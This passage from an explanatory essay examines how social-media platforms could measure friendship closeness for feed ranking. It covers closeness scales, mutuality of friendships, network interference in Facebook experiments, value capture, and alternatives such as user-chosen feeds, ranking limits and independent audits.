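| Report of meaningful contact | No | If repeated | Partly | Only if little depends on it |
| Replies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Later meetings | Yes | Yes | In person only | Mostly |
| Payment demanded | If both answer | If repeated | No | If the offers are real |

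### Asking how close two people are

The quickest way to measure closeness is to show a person seven pairs of circles, from separate to almost entirely overlapping, and ask which pair best represents a relationship. *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2015) tested this scale on 772 adults. It took less than a minute, and the answers had a correlation of 0.85 with an index built from six longer scales (1 would be perfect agreement). *Introducing IOS11 as an extended interactive version* (Baader, Starmer and colleagues, 2024) replaced the seven pictures with a slider with 11 positions. Among 751 people in the UK, the slider tracked a similar index somewhat better than the pictures did.

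A single question can therefore capture most of what a long questionnaire measures, but we know less about how stable the answers are over time. *The effectiveness of group interpersonal synchrony in young autistic adults’ work environment*, a trial protocol, cites a correlation of 0.86 between repeated ratings. That figure comes from only 31 people, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.73 and 0.93. In *Friendship stability in adolescence is associated with ventral striatum responses*, the correlation between teenagers' ratings of their best friend at two survey waves was only 0.45. Some of that difference presumably reflects real changes in the teenagers' friendships.

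Even with a correlation of 0.86, two ratings of an unchanged friendship would typically differ by about half a standard deviation, far more than one post is likely to change the friendship. These errors average out over many friendships. To reliably detect an average change of 0.05 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,800 friendships in each group, or about 6,900 if the correlation were 0.45. The scale could therefore help researchers compare two feeds, but it couldn't be used to decide whether to show Ana a particular post.

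### Ben's side of the friendship

Each rating also comes from only one of the two people in the relationship. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (2016), Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues had 84 students on a course rate one another from "I do not know this person" to "One of my best friends", and predict the ratings they would get back. Students who called someone a friend expected the same in return 94% of the time, but only 53% of the friendships were mutual. The two people's ratings of each other correlated at 0.36. In five other surveys, between 34% and 53% of friendships were mutual.

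The gap between 94% and 53% is somewhat misleading. The first figure counts each student's choices. The second (413 mutual out of 775) appears to count pairs, since 413 is odd and a count of returned choices would be even. If so, students returned about 70% of choices, still well short of what they expected.

One friend can't answer for the other, because people's guesses about how a friend feels closely track their own feelings. The students' predictions of their friends' ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with their own ratings. In *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, teenagers' satisfaction with their friendships had a correlation of 0.80 with how satisfied they thought their friends were.

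A friendship's effects can depend on how the other person sees it. Almaatouq and colleagues analysed a fitness experiment in which 76 people had "buddies" who could see their progress or earn money from it. Participants became more active if their buddies considered them friends, even when the participants didn't feel the same way. If only the participant felt the friendship, there was no clear effect. The sample was small, but asking only the participants would have missed the buddies' view of the friendship, which seemed to be what mattered.

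Getting both friends to rate their friendship is hard. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited joined its 2020 deactivation experiment, though deactivating an account is a much bigger request than answering a one-minute question. Suppose 1% of users answer, independently of one another, and each rates 10 randomly chosen friends out of 150. A platform would then have ratings from both sides for about one friendship in 2.25 million. If 10% answered, it would have them for about one in 22,500. A platform could get a good sample by inviting pairs of friends together, but for everyone else it would have to predict closeness from their activity, and a model of that kind failed to identify about one closest friend in four.

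### Loneliness, contact and prices

A loneliness scale covers a person's whole social life, including dinners and phone calls. But if Ana becomes less lonely, her score can't show whether Ben or a new book club is the reason. In the German panel, loneliness changed little from month to month, so a short test could easily miss an effect. It helps to measure contact as well, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and measured social support and meetings in person, though a fifth of the participants dropped out.

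Researchers can also ask people about contact directly. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) draws on a representative sample of 1,965 US adults. For each service they have used in the past 28 days, people say whether they "experienced a meaningful connection with others" there. The services include texting and FaceTime, so the survey covers some contact that Facebook has no data on. But the answer is only yes or no, so Ana would give the same answer after one good conversation as after thirty. The answer also doesn't identify the friend.

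The Psychology of Technology Institute's *How Have Social Media Experiences Changed from March-September 2023* compares two rounds of the survey. Only FaceTime had a significant rise in meaningful connections, and nearly all the other changes were within the margin of error. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 31% in the share of users reporting such connections would take about 33,000 people in each group. A large platform could survey that many people, but this panel is far too small.

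Replies come from both people and accumulate over years, but publishers readily adapted to them under Facebook's 2018 metric. Meetings are harder to fake. A phone could record how often Ana and Ben are in the same place, but not why. Fowers (2025), drawing on Aristotle, argues that strong friendships need a lot of time together, but that time alone isn't enough. Both people have to want to spend that time together, and do so for the sake of the friendship. Two colleagues may share an office 200 days a year and a divorcing couple may meet every week at a lawyer's, while close friends in different countries may not meet at all.

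The prices people put on relationships vary too much with how researchers obtain them to be reliable for ranking. Aral and colleagues used two methods, which valued one contact at about $7.50 a month on Instagram and 4 cents on Facebook. The difference between the platforms can't explain a gap that wide. Ana also can't give a price if no amount of money would persuade her to cut Ben off.

### When friends are in different groups

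To estimate Δ*R*, researchers have to compare people with different feeds, but friendships between those people distort the comparison, a problem called interference. Suppose Ana gets a new feed that shows her more of her friends' news, and she writes to Ben, who is in the control group with the old feed. Ben benefits from her message, which makes the control group look better off, so the comparison understates the new feed's effect.

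Suppose, in invented units, that a person with the new feed gains 1 from reading friends' news and answering it. Everyone, with or without the feed, also gains up to 3 from the replies they receive, in proportion to the share of their friends who have it. If everybody had the feed, each person would gain 4. In a test that gives it to a random half of users, about half of everyone's friends have it. Ana, who has the feed, then gains 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and Ben, who doesn't, gains 1.5. The test measures a difference of 1, a quarter of the full effect.

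One remedy is to put whole groups of friends on the same feed. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, proposed dividing a network into clusters of closely connected people and assigning each cluster at random. If a share *s* of each person's friendships lies inside their cluster, the test in this example reports

$$1 + 3s$$

With 40% of friendships inside, it reports 2.2, still only a little over half of the full effect.

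*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-week test in which Facebook changed how people reply to Stories by hiding most emojis behind a single icon. Facebook assigned some users individually and others in clusters. The clusters captured about 40% of the relevant ties.

| Outcome | Users assigned individually | Users assigned in clusters |
|---|---|---|
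| Emoji replies sent | −23.6% ± 0.2 | −23.8% ± 0.7 |
| Emoji replies received | +0.7% ± 2.4 | −6.4% ± 0.9 |
| Text replies sent | +11.8% ± 0.2 | +11.1% ± 0.6 |
| Text replies received | −0.1% ± 0.3 | +2.0% ± 0.6 |

The individual test detected no change in the replies people received, because their friends were in both groups. The cluster test did detect a change, but probably greatly underestimated it. Every reply sent is also a reply received, so if everyone had the new design, replies sent and replies received would presumably change by about the same percentage. On that assumption, the cluster test captured about a quarter of the fall in emoji replies received and less than a fifth of the rise in text replies received.

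They also reduce precision. For replies sent, the margins of error were three to four times as wide as in the individual test. If the two arms were about the same size, matching the individual test's precision would take 11 to 19 times as many people.

Interference can also make an effect look too big. Facebook tested moving job advertisements with few applicants up the page. When it assigned the change to individual users, applications to jobs that previously had no applicants rose by 71.8%. But treated users were getting to those jobs first, which left fewer of them for the control group. When Facebook assigned whole commuting areas instead, the rise was 49.7%, and the margin of error grew from 5.1 to 17.8 percentage points.

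Viviano, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Causal clustering*, show how to weigh the two kinds of error. For *K* clusters of equal size, the worst-case squared error is roughly

$$(\phi b)^2 + \frac{\psi}{K}$$

Here φ is the largest effect that friends' feeds could have on a person, *b* is the average share of a person's friends outside their cluster, and ψ reflects how much the outcome varies. If people are assigned individually, *b* is 1 and *K* is the number of users. Suppose a million users form 10,000 clusters, *b* is 0.6 and ψ is 1.

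| Largest effect of friends' feeds (φ) | Individual assignment | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| 0.005 | 0.000026 | 0.000109 |

Clusters are better only when friends' feeds have a large enough effect on the outcome. Using Facebook's messaging network, Viviano and colleagues put that threshold at about 0.3 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes. The effect on whether friends hear from each other could well be larger.

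The effect on Ana's friendship with Ben is harder to measure. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) reports that clustering helps less when social interactions are weak, and Facebook built its Stories clusters from past interactions. After six years of silence, Ana and Ben would probably fall into different clusters, so the test would miss much of the effect on dormant ties like theirs.

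LinkedIn instead builds each cluster around one member, so it can change the feeds of that member's contacts and measure the effect on the member. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), a revised version of this design increased the sample size fivefold. Such a design could include Ben if researchers chose Ana's contacts from her full friend list rather than her recent activity.

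### Whether friends can have scores

A score treats friends as interchangeable sources of benefit, and better experiments wouldn't answer this philosophical objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* explains the problem. If Ben's friendship is valuable because of what it adds to Ana's life, anyone who added as much would do just as well, and she should "trade up" to anyone who added more. Most people would find that a poor sort of friendship, because friendship normally involves caring about the other person for their own sake.

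Philosophers usually answer that friends share a history, which no newcomer can have. But suppose Ben goes through a bad time and loses the qualities that first drew Ana to him. Their history may explain why she stays his friend, but it's unclear how it justifies her staying, and the encyclopedia treats this as an unsolved problem. Adding history to a ranking score doesn't solve it. A score that includes the number of years Ana has known someone gives the same credit for those years to Ben and to an old classmate she has known just as long.

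This objection is strong against any number meant to express what Ben is worth to Ana, but weaker against a score that only fills one slot in a feed. Ana can choose which friend to call one evening without treating her friends as interchangeable, and a feed also has to put something first. But if the feed gives every slot to someone else for six years, the result is much the same as if Ana had replaced Ben.

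A score can also replace the value it stands for. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when a person with rich or still-forming values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it take over their decisions. People may still say they care about friendship while judging their friendships by the number.

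Snapchat's friend rankings encouraged teenagers to think this way. Nguyen's account also covers organizations, and Facebook came close to the same thinking when it judged a proposed fix to its "meaningful social interactions" metric by how the fix affected that metric. Hiding a closeness score from users would protect them more than the company's staff, who would still see it.

Nguyen accepts some uses of numbers. A person can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop if they don't. A platform could treat a measure of closeness the same way, if someone had the authority to drop it. Nguyen also argues that shared targets suit large collective projects such as vaccination better than personal matters such as family life. Friendship seems more like family life, which is a reason to doubt that one formula could suit billions of people.

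The best reply is that Facebook will put something at the top of Ana's feed whether or not anyone has measured her friendship with Ben. If nobody measures it, Facebook will keep ranking by engagement, using predicted comments and minutes spent, which are also standardized numbers but are less closely connected to what she values.

This answers the objection to measuring at all, but it doesn't show that platforms should rank by the result. A "closeness" score may be more dangerous than a count of minutes watched because people are more likely to trust it. Platforms can also change a feed without ranking by closeness.

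### Control, limits and audits

Ana could choose whose posts she always sees. She wouldn't have to explain why Ben matters to her, and no model would have to infer it. But many people never change a default setting, and Ana would have to remember Ben to choose him. Her choice also wouldn't account for what Ben gains from hearing from her.

A limit on ranking would require less of Ana. A platform could guarantee, for example, that each friend's first original post of the month appears ahead of any stranger's. If Ana has 150 friends who each have a 1 in 20 chance of posting on a given day, about 118 of them will post at least once in 30 days, which comes to about four guaranteed posts a day. The rule needs no data on closeness, and friends gain nothing from posting more often. Many of these posts would be dull, though, and if her friend Ben had already posted a photograph of his lunch that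 month, his news about moving home would be ranked like any other post.

Periodic audits would use the measures to compare averages, which is what they do best. Twice a year, researchers could ask a sample of pairs of friends, assigned to different feeds in clusters, how close they feel and whether they have spoken or met anywhere. The court in the FTC case dismissed Meta's general sentiment surveys as mostly noise, but answers about a named friend should depend less on the company's reputation. Users would have little reason to game the survey, since their answers wouldn't affect their own feeds, but the company might try to, so outsiders should choose the sample. The Neely Center already surveys a national panel independently of the platforms, though not about particular friendships. Audits would still be slow, and platforms couldn't use them to choose which post to show next.

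Privacy is another reason to prefer audits to a score for every friendship. To count contact outside its own app, a platform would need call records, messages from other apps or people's locations, so a more complete score would be more intrusive. The scores would show whom Ana confides in and, since many friendships are one-sided, who doesn't return her affection. Ben might never have agreed to let anyone rate him. In an audit, both friends could consent, and the researchers could delete their individual answers after calculating the averages.
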